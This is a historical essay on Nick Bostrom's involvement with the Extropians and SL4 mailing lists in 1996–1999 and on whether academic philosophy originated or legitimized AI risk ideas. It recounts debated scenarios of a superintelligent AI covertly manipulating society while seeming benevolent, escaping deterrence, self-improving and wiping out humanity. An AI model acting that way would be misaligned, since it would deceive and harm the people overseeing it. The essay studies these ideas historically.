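# Nick Bostrom between the Extropians and Oxford philosophy: did he originate AI risk ideas or legitimize them?

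## What were the Extropian networks, and what is disputed about Bostrom's place in them?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. His best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), is about intellects that far outperform the best human minds in practically every field, and the danger they could pose. He also writes about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In the 1990s, while still a student, Bostrom joined email discussions among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. These discussions covered dangerous AI, among other subjects. Bostrom belonged to both the transhumanists and the philosophers, so the question of who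 deserves credit for the idea that advanced AI could end in catastrophe is partly about him.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself as a species, but a movement took longer to form. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes separate groups in the 1970s and 1980s, each devoted to one subject: life extension, space colonies, or cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The groups had little contact with one another, and in Bostrom's account their shared values did not yet form a worldview.

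Max More had emigrated from Britain to California and changed his surname from O'Connor to remind himself to keep improving. In 1988 he and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. They coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as a measure of intelligence, energy, experience, growth and several other good things. His followers called themselves Extropians and subscribed, more or less, to five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order reflected the group's libertarian politics, and More later replaced it with "open society".

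Sources disagree about when More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the conferences and the email list. Bostrom gives 1992. An online history of the group, *The Subculture*, gives 1990 and adds a third founder, the futurist FM-2030. The difference doesn't affect Bostrom's story, because he arrived several years after either date. The same history reports that some Extropians had their own handshake, took new names and came to events dressed as space colonists. This would not have helped a philosopher much if he wanted colleagues to take machine intelligence seriously, and in 2005 Bostrom himself mentioned the "cultishness" that critics saw in the movement's early gatherings.

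### How the email list worked

For most people the Extropians were a mailing list. McFadzean (1996), the list's manager, explained in a welcome text he reposted that October that replies went to the whole list by default, and anyone who wanted to answer one person had to enter that person's address by hand. Exchanges between two people therefore tended to become public. Subscribers labelled their messages with tags such as PHIL or SCI, and a public archive kept every message.

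In *Apology for an Old Email* (January 2023), Bostrom recalled that the list was unmoderated and apologised for a message with a racial slur that he had posted there 26 years earlier. No editor approved messages before they went out, but the list did have rules. McFadzean forbade fights and insults, and described a private legal code with a judge (the list administrator) and an adjudicator for appeals. In *META* (1998), Greg Burch, an attorney and a director of the institute, announced a fuller procedure. Any subscriber could complain about a message after first trying to settle the matter privately. The institute would then talk to both sides, and either expel the offender or take no action. The loser could ask for an appeal before a panel of ordinary members.

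The posts are useful to anyone who wants to reconstruct who thought what and when, because they are dated first thoughts that no referee or editor improved. But without that review, their quality was uneven. Bostrom remembered occasional interesting ideas amid a great deal of silly or offensive material, and admitted to contributing all three kinds.

McFadzean told newcomers that the list was for exchanging new information and techniques, and that anyone who defended socialised medicine or a natural death at sixty could expect other subscribers to refute the argument and eventually ignore it. The listed interests included artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, life extension and individualist approaches to politics. The recommended books included *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, *Engines of Creation* by Eric Drexler, on molecular nanotechnology, and *Matter and Consciousness*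 by the academic philosopher Paul Churchland. The list of interests did not include the dangers of any of these technologies, so a newcomer in 1996 first encountered AI as something to look forward to.

Among the regulars of the mid-1990s, Bostrom singles out Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden and later his co-author; the economist Robin Hanson; the programmer Hal Finney; and Alexander Chislenko. He wrote that the quality of their conversations varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were in some ways "far advanced" over anything in print. He was working at Oxford when he published this and had no professional reason to overpraise a mailing list, though as a former participant he had a personal one.

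The record of the list's early years is incomplete. The list began as a private service for paying members, most of whom knew each other. Burch's account implies that it changed its software and dropped the fee around the middle of 1995. In July 1996, after a further move to a new server, More noted that posts were "now appearing" in an archive. Harvey Newstrom, a longtime member, told the list in June 1999 that nobody had archived the early days and that members had not been allowed to copy posts to outsiders. Yudkowsky (1999) quoted Newstrom in a reply titled *Re: Nextropians* and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

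He was mostly joking, but the loss makes it hard to establish who said something first on the Extropians list. Any such claim applies only to the surviving messages, which start in about July 1996. Somebody may have set out a complete case for the danger of AI on the list in 1993 and left no public trace of it, and Bostrom's earliest surviving post may not be his first.

### The split that produced SL4

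Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI without an academic post, was one of the list's most energetic members and grew impatient with it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a separate list in April for "Singularitarians". They wanted to bring about the Singularity, the upheaval they expected from smarter-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. He praised the Extropians for "sparkles of concentrated future shock" but passed on complaints that they said too little about what to do now, that nobody in the conversation had the resources to do it, and that too many of the posts were poor. To address this, he planned to vet every new member himself. He also ruled out general discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality on the new list, and sent anyone who wanted it back to the Extropians.

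SL4 followed within a year. The name is short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which Yudkowsky ranked future technologies by how much they shock people who hear of them. Issa Rice, in *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000. A former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels beyond what they already know, and that he wanted a place for those who could. Subscribers mainly discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and argued over whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The former subscriber was writing more than twenty years after the events and admits to gaps, for instance about which well-known people were on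 which list. But there is little reason to doubt the main point, that SL4 came out of the Extropians list and made the danger of AI a central topic.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4, which was moderated, a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over repeated basics. In the same message, he advertised an online chat for SL4 members on a server lent by the Extropy Institute, so the split was hardly a feud. People read and wrote on both lists.

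Bostrom also wrote on SL4. In a message of 1 October with the subject line *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Michael Wilson (2004) quotes him announcing that he had finished an essay, half-written since 2001, on how evolution could lead to dystopia. Wilson adds that he hopes to attend Bostrom's talk the following weekend at ExtroBritannia, a British transhumanist gathering. Bostrom was by then a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, whereas his apology mentions only occasional posts to the Extropians as a student in London.

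### Bostrom's two careers side by side

The academic dates in the table below come from Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*. In early 1998, he and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), a general organisation for transhumanists of all political views, which later took the name Humanity+. In 2004 he also co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with many of the same people.

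| Years | Academic post or degree | Transhumanist activity in the same years |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | University of Gothenburg: BA in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI | None on record |
| 1994–1996 | Stockholm University: MA in philosophy and physics | None on record; public list archive starts about July 1996 |
| 1996 | King's College London: astrophysics and relativity, with an MSc thesis in computational neuroscience | Posts to the Extropians list, from 1996 at the latest |
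| 1996–2000 | London School of Economics (LSE): PhD in philosophy | More posts; co-founds the WTA in 1998 |
| 2000–2002 | Yale University: lecturer | Helps to reorganise the WTA from 2001; sits on its new board |
| 2003–2005 | Oxford: British Academy postdoctoral fellow | Co-founds the IEET; posts to SL4 in 2004 |
| 2005–2024 | Oxford: director of FHI, and professor from 2008 | WTA board until January 2010; IEET chair until about the end of 2011 |

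Bostrom gave up his Humanity+ board seat and the IEET chair about two years apart. IEET (2010) reported on 8 January that he and three colleagues, James Hughes, George Dvorsky and Mike Treder, were leaving the Humanity+ board after eight years. All four belonged to the IEET and left together, so the announcement gives little support to the idea that Bostrom was shedding an affiliation that was awkward for an Oxford professor. One reader commented underneath that it looked like a formal "divorce" between the two organisations, but that may be too strong, as two other IEET people stayed on the board and one of them, Ben Goertzel, was to chair it. Bostrom kept the IEET chair for nearly two more years. IEET (2011) announced on 16 December that he would step down after six years and become a senior fellow, and mentioned how much work he already had at FHI. The dates are fairly certain, but his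 motives remain uncertain because friendly organisations do not usually print unflattering reasons for a departure.

Bostrom had been studying philosophy at university since 1992, about four years before his earliest surviving posts, so the common picture of him as a transhumanist who later acquired academic credentials is mistaken. He was never outside academic philosophy for long after that. By 1999, while still a doctoral student, he had published an article in *Mind*, one of the leading philosophy journals, on the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument that humanity may not have very long left.

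Bostrom reached Oxford in 2003, some seven years after he began posting and five years after he co-founded the WTA. The second picture, of an Oxford philosopher who condescended to join the futurists, therefore also gets the order wrong. While he was arguing with Extropians, he had philosophical training, supervisors and eventually a few publications, but no Oxford post and no institute. Any authority the Oxford name later lent to his views on AI can't have helped him on the mailing lists of the 1990s.

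He did have dual membership, meaning here that he took part in transhumanist networks and academic philosophy during the same period. On the evidence above, this lasted from 1996 until at least the end of 2011, and for about the last six of those years he was also running an Oxford institute. He was open about this. BenBella Books, which published his essay on *The Matrix* in 2003, introduced him as a Yale philosopher and, in the next sentence, as the founder of the WTA. The biography on Edge's *Nick Bostrom* page opens with his directorship of FHI and later mentions the WTA and the IEET. The overlap in dates does not show whether ideas travelled from one community to the other, or in which direction.

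### Originated or legitimized?

People dispute whether academic philosophers originated the idea that advanced AI is a grave risk or legitimized an idea that came from transhumanist circles. Both "originated" and "legitimized" need clear definitions, because people can easily agree about the facts and still disagree about which word applies.

Originating an idea can mean being the first to state it, to argue for it or to build it into a theory, and a different person may do each. In his own history, Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement, in 1965, of the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, and so on. Good wrote this long before there were any Extropians, and he was not a professional philosopher. Legitimizing an idea means making it acceptable to an audience that had ignored it, through argument, publication, institution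 or reputation. A person can do this for their own idea or for somebody else's.

Bostrom's CV supports the view that he originated ideas, stating that his work "pioneered" many of those that now frame thinking about humanity's future. A CV is written to promote its subject, so one should discount the claim accordingly. Still, the wording is careful, because the list of pioneered concepts includes existential risk but not the danger of AI. The CV claims only that *Superintelligence* "helped spark a global conversation about the future of AI", which a book can do for ideas that already existed.

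The second side can also quote Bostrom. In 2005 he wrote that academia had "picked up the ball" on transhumanist matters over the previous couple of decades, and in his apology he said that the good ideas from the Extropians list had since appeared elsewhere in a more developed and readable form. He did not say who had developed them, and some of that work may be his own. In *A New Focus for the IEET*, the IEET credits FHI with putting AI risks "on the international agenda", which means bringing them to international attention and leaves open where the ideas came from. The IEET counts Bostrom among its founders, so it is not a neutral judge of his influence.

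The remark about the ball is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two of the ethics books Bostrom discusses in his survey of the academic work, Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and Jonathan Glover's *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, came out in 1984, four years before the first issue of *Extropy*, so Parfit and Glover were not drawing on the Extropians. But neither book is about dangerous machines. Parfit wrote on personal identity and duties to future generations, and Glover mainly on genetics and on technologies that could make society more transparent. On AI risk, the Extropians could well have come before the academics. Settling that requires comparing, date by date, what Bostrom and others posted on the lists with what he later published.

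## What did Bostrom argue about dangerous AI on the mailing lists?

Bostrom's main posts about dangerous AI on the Extropians list come from three short periods: late August and early September 1996, the second half of 1998, and February and March 1999. He was a student in London throughout, and he was nearly always objecting to someone else's view. Robin Hanson thought that law and force would keep AIs in line. Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to work out what was right and then do it. Billy Brown, another subscriber, thought it wrong to fix an AI's values in advance and doubted that it would work.

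### Could the police stop a malicious AI?

Max More raised the subject in August 1996, in a thread called "Thinking about the future...". He suggested that superintelligent programs might arrive before good robots. They would have no bodies, but they could run on the computer networks people depend on and use that position for extortion. So he wanted researchers to think about the values they built into such programs.

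Hanson replied on 26 August that More attributed too much to values and too little to social institutions. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, he wrote, and this has little to do with how much individual Americans value Mexican lives. Armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need each other. Hanson expected AIs to fit into the same arrangements, as long as nobody enslaved them and they could own property and form alliances. He thought people did have to fear an AI that could do their job better for less money. He added the next day that legal and military deterrence works on agents with a wide variety of values, so it would not matter much whether an AI's values were good.

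On 30 August Bostrom asked whether this meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave humans alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come for it. He feared he had misunderstood Hanson again. Hanson replied within the hour that Bostrom had understood him perfectly. In the worst case, Hanson wrote, "we would hunt it down and kill it", and if that did not deter the AI, perhaps we would kill its kin too.

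Bostrom set out his objection on 3 September. He conceded that if an AI only somewhat cleverer than a brilliant human misbehaved in a laboratory, somebody would switch it off. If it misbehaved while running a banking system, the losses could be large, but humanity would survive unless someone had also put it in charge of the American nuclear arsenal. Transhumanists, however, were usually talking about a machine a million times faster than any human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. Given time, such a machine could change a society's attitudes and policies through a series of suggestions that each seemed reasonable. Deterrence would fail because the machine would appear decent and concerned for everyone's welfare throughout, and nobody would notice the offence.

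The manipulation's success would depend on how much psychology and sociology an AI could learn in a few years that humans had not yet discovered, and on how close humanity already was to disaster. Bostrom described society as nearly chaotic, so that small disturbances often have large and unexpected effects. But it also has regularities, and a superhuman observer might see and use patterns that humans would dismiss as coincidence. If a medical experiment could produce a deadly virus as a by-product, or a small incident could set China and the United States against each other, the AI would need to intervene only slightly. He concluded that a single malicious, full-blown AI would more likely than not be able to annihilate humanity within decades.

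He gave no evidence that society contains the useful kind of regularity, and he assumed the malice. Three people replied the same day, and none disputed that the machine would be powerful enough.

Hanson granted that a world far behind "one mean super-AI" would be at its mercy, just as it would be at the mercy of one person with sole control of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or homemade black holes. But he expected no AI to get very far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. Dan Clemmensen thought Bostrom was too cautious. He argued that an AI could add computing capacity, become cleverer, and use that cleverness to find further improvements, so a malicious one would need weeks rather than decades. He also thought that even without malice, an AI was likely to destroy humanity as a side effect unless actively preserving humanity was one of its goals.

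In *Thinking about the future*, Forste (1996) doubted that a superintelligence would set out to destroy civilisation, though he agreed that it could succeed if it did. He thought it would probably have many other projects that went better with human cooperation, and that these would restrain any destructive aim, much as the desire for sex, money and influence usually restrains bloodlust in people. He wondered whether he was ignoring a real danger and asked for counterarguments. The obvious one is that humans need each other's cooperation because they are roughly equal in power, and a machine that could manage without humans might not have that reason for restraint.

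### Self-improvement and inherited values

Bostrom answered Hanson on 4 September, first attacking the assumption that no AI would be far ahead. He argued that an AI clever enough to find a radical improvement to its own design would become cleverer and could then find the next improvement sooner. He credited this idea to Clemmensen, qualifying the credit with "I think". If nanotechnology could do what Eric Drexler expected, he argued, access to one laboratory would be enough for the AI to take off, and the contest would be over before anyone else knew it had started.

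He then supposed that he was wrong about the speed and that AI would develop more slowly. The first AI's discoveries would then spread, and other people would use them to build more AIs, which could serve as Hanson's police force. But the later AIs would in effect be the first one's offspring, and Bostrom expected them to inherit some of its basic properties, possibly including its values. A bad first AI might influence computer development so that its successors silently agreed that "getting rid of the human pest" was desirable.

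Bostrom listed three ways the first AI could turn out bad. First, the programmers could make a mistake. Second, a bad group could build the AI for military or commercial purposes. That group would have to be powerful to get there first, and would be more powerful afterwards, so its values would probably go into later AIs as well. Third, sufficiently intelligent beings might all converge on the same values, perhaps because values are in some sense objective, and might see that annihilating humans was for the best. He added in brackets, "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?"

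In the second and third cases, policing would fail even if development was slow and the first AI had no influence on the rest, because a common cause would give all the AIs the same bad values. This is a good reply to Hanson, but it works less well if rival groups build AIs independently and each makes its AI loyal to the group. That is closer to what Hanson had in mind when he wrote of AIs allied with different nations and corporations. Bostrom did not explain why such AIs would side with each other against the people they worked for.

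### Superintelligence and the singleton

In the summer of 1998 Bostrom was using the list to assemble an FAQ on transhumanism. On 14 July he added several topics that the subscriber Michael Nielsen had suggested, including dangers and superintelligence (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*). He assumed that anything posted in the thread became common intellectual property that everyone could cut and paste, so it would be risky to attribute every sentence of the drafts to him.

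His draft entry on superintelligence followed on 4 August. In *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) counted wisdom and social skills among the fields in which a superintelligence would outdo the best human brains. His definition left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a digital computer, a network or an augmented human brain. He distinguished weak superintelligence, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superintelligence, which would also be better in kind. He pointed out that a dog's brain would not become a human one no matter how much it was sped up.

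In the entry, Bostrom called for people to think hard, before anyone built such a thing, about how to make its arrival benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought this would require economists, philosophers, military strategists, politicians, science-fiction writers and others, as well as computer scientists. His question had shifted since 1996 from whether anyone could restrain a bad AI to what people should do beforehand.

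Bostrom's term "singleton" dates from the same months. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent much of September debating the Singularity on the list with Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who had popularised the term. On 8 September, in a related thread, Yudkowsky credited Bostrom with predicting a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom corrected him, saying he had defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. There could be any amount of competition inside it. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the fairly near future, and he linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper about it.

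By 22 November Bostrom still had no definition of a singleton that satisfied him, so he explained the concept through three remarks. First, a singleton does not have to be one mind, and could contain many independent ones, including human minds. Second, the concept has more to do with global efficiency. Hanson had written a paper about colonists who burn up the resources of the cosmos in a race to expand, and a singleton would rule out that kind of waste. Third, the hypothesis does not specify the singleton's goal, which could be any of a large number, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion.

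Peter McCluskey replied that this sounded like a noncoercive world government, and that the oddness of the phrase showed how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires. Bostrom answered on 29 November that freedom from coercion doesn't mean getting everything one wants. He imagined people living as uploads, minds copied onto computers. A singleton could arrange their world so that nobody was physically able to hurt anyone, steal, or forcibly stop others from forming their own communities. He didn't address the harder question of how to give a singleton this goal rather than another.

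The machine that Bostrom feared in 1996, so far ahead that nobody could check it, would be a singleton if it lasted. But a singleton could be either a catastrophe or a protection against one, depending on its goals. In the November post he gave this as the reason for thinking about the subject. Yudkowsky believed that the world after the Singularity could take care of itself, while Bostrom thought that several outcomes were possible and that human choices made up to the last moment might decide between them.

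### Would a superintelligence do what is right?

The disagreement came into the open in December. On the 2nd, Yudkowsky (1998) told another subscriber that anyone who put survival first was "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". In his view, evolution had produced human goals for its own purposes. He thought there were probably real answers to questions about what to aim for, just as there are real objects behind what people see, and he wanted to follow those answers instead of the evolved goals. His priority was that a greater intelligence should exist, and once it did, he would have "handed over the responsibility".

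He also had an independent argument for speed. As technology advances, he argued, bringing about the Singularity or destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology can do either. Slowing down would not change the number of technological risks, and it would give people more time to blow themselves up with the weapons they already had.

On 4 December, Bostrom objected to Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He wrote that people may not know it in detail or with certainty, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If they already knew some moral truths, he argued, they could no longer assume that the right thing was to cause a Singularity no matter what. He suggested that it might also be right for people now alive to survive into the world that followed. If postponing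 the Singularity by one year would greatly improve everyone's chances of survival, Bostrom was "pretty sure" that people ought to wait.

Bostrom's reply to the charge that evolution had made human morality arbitrary was "so what?" He argued that one could call the laws of physics arbitrary too, and they would be no less real. On 11 December he explained to another subscriber that he relied partly on how English speakers use the word "wrong". He was not claiming that ethics has objective truths. Relying on usage makes his argument less ambitious than it first looks, but it also means that he could use it without settling what morality is.

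Yudkowsky replied within hours. He thought it at least 90 per cent likely that such torture is not right, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. But he feared that human morality was mistaken as well as arbitrary, as the belief in a flat Earth had been mistaken. He argued that if preserving living people really was moral, superintelligences would follow the same reasoning and do it, so he suggested leaving the moral obligations to them. He admitted that there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind them, but saw no way to find out except to try.

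The two men soon settled their quarrel about certainty, and Yudkowsky (1998) wrote on 6 December that they were "basically in agreement" there. They disagreed about what a superintelligence would do with moral knowledge. Bostrom's argument on this point was the most important in any of his list posts, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted it in full in another message that day, to answer it. Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. Some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He might agree that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognise what is good, but whether it was motivated to act accordingly was "a different question" that depended on how altruistic it was. He therefore argued that its builders should give it strong moral drives, preferably ones tied to a moral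 system that placed great value on human survival.

Philosophers discuss this as the relation between moral judgement and motivation. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that lying is wrong has, for that reason alone, at least some motive not to lie. Externalists hold that the motive comes from elsewhere, such as sympathy or upbringing, so a person could judge correctly and not care. The usual example of such a person is the amoralist. David Hume made a related argument in the eighteenth century, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Bostrom cited nobody and used neither label. Yudkowsky used the word "Externalism" in a different sense, for his two assumptions that moral questions have real answers and that nobody yet knows them.

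Bostrom sounds like an externalist, though his argument does not require it. Most internalists accept that other desires can outweigh a moral motive, as when someone stays in bed despite knowing they should get up. So even if they are right, a superintelligence with a weak desire to do right and a strong desire for something else would be dangerous. A stricter internalist could say that a machine with no moral motivation had never judged anything to be wrong, and had only learned to predict when humans would use the word. Internalism could then still be true, but the machine would be no less dangerous to humans.

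Bostrom's evidence was weak, because wicked geniuses show only that humans can be intelligent without being good, which is little direct evidence about minds far outside the human range. But the burden of proof was on Yudkowsky, since handing over responsibility would be safe only if intelligence and goodness went together somewhere above that range. He hoped they would but gave no argument for it.

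Bostrom had earlier conflated the two. In his third case of 1996, the AIs see that annihilating humans is for the best, and that alone makes them want to do it. The later distinction splits this case into two questions, whether there is such a truth and whether a machine that knew it would care.

### The two-step remedy

In the message that quoted him, Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that the builders might choose the wrong values, or values that conflicted, in which case the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and said a clumsy definition could leave people kept alive for ever, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their own boredom, screaming until their minds gave out and then continuing to scream. He argued that a mistake in the original values would either cancel out or grow, with no telling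 where the growth would end. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers instead of starting with a particular set of them. He put the chance that "AI coercions" could lead to paradise at 1 per cent, in a case where the alternative was extermination.

Bostrom (1998) replied on 7 December with a two-step remedy. People should first define a moral system that placed great value on their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The definition did not have to cover every case, he argued, because a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and "right" and how they intended to apply them.

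Bostrom's answer to the question of what would happen if the builders got it wrong was, "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought the endless screaming unlikely and proposed safeguards to make it even less likely, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He was sure Yudkowsky could think of more if he tried. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone would still have to define who counted as a human or a descendant, and the builders would have to get the clause right the first time.

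Yudkowsky had also compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed latching on to it as early as possible, before it gathered speed, and climbing into the driver's seat. He agreed that the technology was coming, and in his first message of the exchange he had called building superintelligence an ultimately wise idea, but he wanted time to prepare.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky never agreed about whether it was moral to favour humans. Yudkowsky thought that making sure a superintelligence was kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children. Bostrom was willing to ensure that kindness even if doing so was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He added that the universe had plenty of resources for a few people who refused to upload. He also argued that if human life did turn out to have great moral value, a selfish superintelligence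 that destroyed it would have done something hundreds of times worse than Hitler did, so sparing humans was a sensible insurance policy even for someone as unsure about morality as Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky later changed his mind about designing an AI's values. The subtitle of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes the work as an analysis of "benevolent goal architectures", which is much closer to what he had rejected in 1998. Bostrom supported designing an AI's values before Yudkowsky did, though the December posts do not show that Bostrom persuaded him.

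### Would an AI keep the values it starts with?

The FAQ brought the subject back in February 1999. Billy Brown objected to its suggestion that people should program superintelligent beings to follow a moral code. He called this mind control, no different from doing the same to one's children, and did not believe it would last forever in beings that could modify themselves.

Bostrom replied on 23 February that responsible parents do shape their children's values, and that a child as powerful as a posthuman without such shaping would be like a clever, egomaniac toddler with nuclear weapons. Changing an existing adult's mind against their will is different, he argued, because it would violate rights that person already has. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, no such person exists. The builders are choosing which of several possible superintelligences will exist, and they can choose values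 that it will be happy to have. On 25 February, in *Transhumanist medical ethics?*, Bostrom (1999) applied the same thinking to human offspring and denied that morality requires parents to leave their children's traits to chance.

Bostrom answered Brown's second point by saying that nobody wants to change their own fundamental values. He argued that an AI that cared about people would have no more reason to look for a way around that value than humans have to abolish their survival instinct when they learn that it evolved. On 24 February he said that he would leave the machine free to think about morality and even to rewrite its fundamental values, but that it would not want to rewrite them. If its makers gave it respect for human rights as a fundamental value, he argued, it could "transform itself into a power beyond all human understanding" and still not harm anyone.

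Bostrom was "almost tempted" to define a fundamental value as a preference that its owner would not want to change. Under this definition, an AI certainly will not want to change its fundamental values, but the argument becomes less useful because the values its builders programmed may not be fundamental in this sense.

Brown asked how anyone would make sure the AI kept to its directives, since an AI that started from "harming humans is wrong" could extend the rule to all living things and blow up McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom replied on 25 February that the problem was hard for semi-intelligent machines but, paradoxically, easier for a superintelligence, because its makers could state its values in a human language. They could avoid unintended consequences by also giving it the desire to interpret those values as they had intended. He said this was easy, but it isn't, because the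 desire to follow the makers' intentions is itself a value, and somebody has to put it into the machine correctly before the machine can help interpret the others.

When Brown suggested that the AI might decide to improve its own goal system, Bostrom asked, "Improve according to what standard?" An agent has to judge a change in its goals by the goals it currently has.

Yudkowsky joined in the same day and questioned whether there would be any goals to preserve. He praised Bostrom's AIs as "reasonably alien", but he thought that separate goal systems were peculiar to human minds and that superintelligences probably would not have them. He argued that an AI could make choices based on its knowledge and reasoning, without any initial goals. Because those choices would change as the AI became more intelligent, he considered an absolutely constant goal system illusory.

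Bostrom answered on 27 February that intelligent behaviour is purposeful action, and that explaining an action as purposeful means mentioning what the agent is trying to achieve and how it plans to do so. By definition, then, any system that behaves intelligently has goals. He did not claim that it must also have emotions. A cold but shrewd military commander can do his job without feeling anything, but he must know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

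Yudkowsky and Bostrom were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky denied that an AI needs a separate component to store its goals. Bostrom claimed that anyone who describes an AI's behaviour as intelligent must attribute goals to it, which could be true even if the AI has no such component. But Bostrom also needed those goals to stay the same over time, and that does not follow from his claim about how we describe behaviour.

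On 28 February, after further comments from Brown, Bostrom conceded that AIs at about the human level might well misapply their principles. But he argued that people could handle such AIs with ordinary precautions, such as confining the AI or having a group watch what it did, and that only seriously superhuman malicious minds were a real danger. He also conceded that fundamental values can change, though not through rational choice, except in one special case involving mind scans.

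Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values whenever they change religion. Bostrom gave three answers on 1 March. Some changes, he said, are not rational choices, such as those at puberty. Values that people call fundamental are often more like an official policy, since otherwise everyone would willingly suffer torment and death for them. And when people discover a conflict between two values, they work out a weighted compromise, which he argued shows that neither was fundamental. Given these replies, it is hard to think of any conversion that would count against his view. Yudkowsky said that his own fundamental value was now "do what is right". Bostrom found that vacuous, since it hardly differs from wanting to do whatever is best.

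Bostrom also changed his emphasis when discussing competition between AIs. On 24 February he had repeated Hans Moravec's hope that the market would favour friendly robots because nobody would buy nasty ones, though he wanted a ban on building AIs recklessly or maliciously. By 28 February he was warning that selection might produce selfish AIs that were indifferent to human welfare, wiped out humanity and took its resources. When Yudkowsky asked who would be stupid enough to build an AI that wanted to survive and compete, Bostrom suspected that many people would. He argued that even if nobody did, such a mind could evolve wherever AIs varied and passed on their traits.

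On 27 March Bostrom made an argument that did not depend on malice. Brown could not see why a vastly powerful AI would care about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied in two sentences that if the AI was even slightly better off with the atoms in human bodies than without them, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical. In 1996 he had spoken of a "malicious" AI, while Clemmensen had warned that humanity could die as a side effect. Two and a half years later Bostrom was making much the same point as Clemmensen.

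### How much did he post, and where?

In his 2023 apology, Bostrom recalled that he had "occasionally posted" for a few years as a student in London. That may be fair for the whole period, but he posted often when a subject interested him. He sent at least five messages between 4 and 11 December 1998, and at least seven in the week from 23 February 1999. Several of these messages answer other people's arguments line by line. He also dated the list to the mid-1990s, although most of his posts on AI are from 1998 and 1999.

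Bostrom still posted to the list after he left London. On 8 November 2001 he wrote from the philosophy department at Yale, replying to a subscriber who had asked about disasters that people cause by preparing for them. For example, people might have to simulate every possible hostile mind to defend against them all, and would create those minds by simulating them. Bostrom replied that superintelligence would help to keep the world safe from them. His reply assumes that a friendly superintelligence already exists, and he had spent the winter of 1998–99 explaining how to get one. This short message doesn't show that he was a regular on the list in his Yale years, but it does show that the recollection in his apology is incomplete. He wrote the apology more than twenty years later, and he had an obvious reason not to exaggerate his part in the list.

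Bostrom's part on SL4 seems to have been small. Only one message by him has turned up, the 2004 announcement of an essay on human evolution, although others may exist in the archive. He offered the essay "on a vaguely related note" to an ongoing discussion. In reply, Michael Wilson worried about minds that engineered away their own subjective experience to compete better, and called this a justification for "Bostrom's singleton". So at least one SL4 subscriber expected others to know Bostrom's term without an explanation.

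Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), supports Bostrom's remark that the list's good ideas have since appeared elsewhere. Muehlhauser wrote that the list contained many important new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and others later developed in public. His collection of posts started in 1998 because he understood that subscribers had agreed to keep earlier ones private. It therefore did not include the 1996 argument with Hanson.

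Bostrom developed some of these ideas himself, and he was planning to do so while he posted. He had an unfinished paper on the singleton, and in December 1998 he told Yudkowsky that he hoped to write another over the Christmas holiday on how to control a superintelligence. He returned to the gap between moral thinking and motivation in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and to the singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005).

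## Why did Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association?

Bostrom wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously. By the autumn of 1997, several students had told him that they hoped to write a thesis on a transhumanist subject but struggled to convince their professors that it was more than science fiction. On 25 October Bostrom (1997), in *Foundations of Transhumanism*, told the Extropians list about a new website that might help. He thought transhumanists had done fairly well at popularising their ideas but had written very little that an academic journal could publish. The site linked to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he admitted was not really academic. Where he could find nothing suitable, he sometimes added a short paper of his own as a placeholder.

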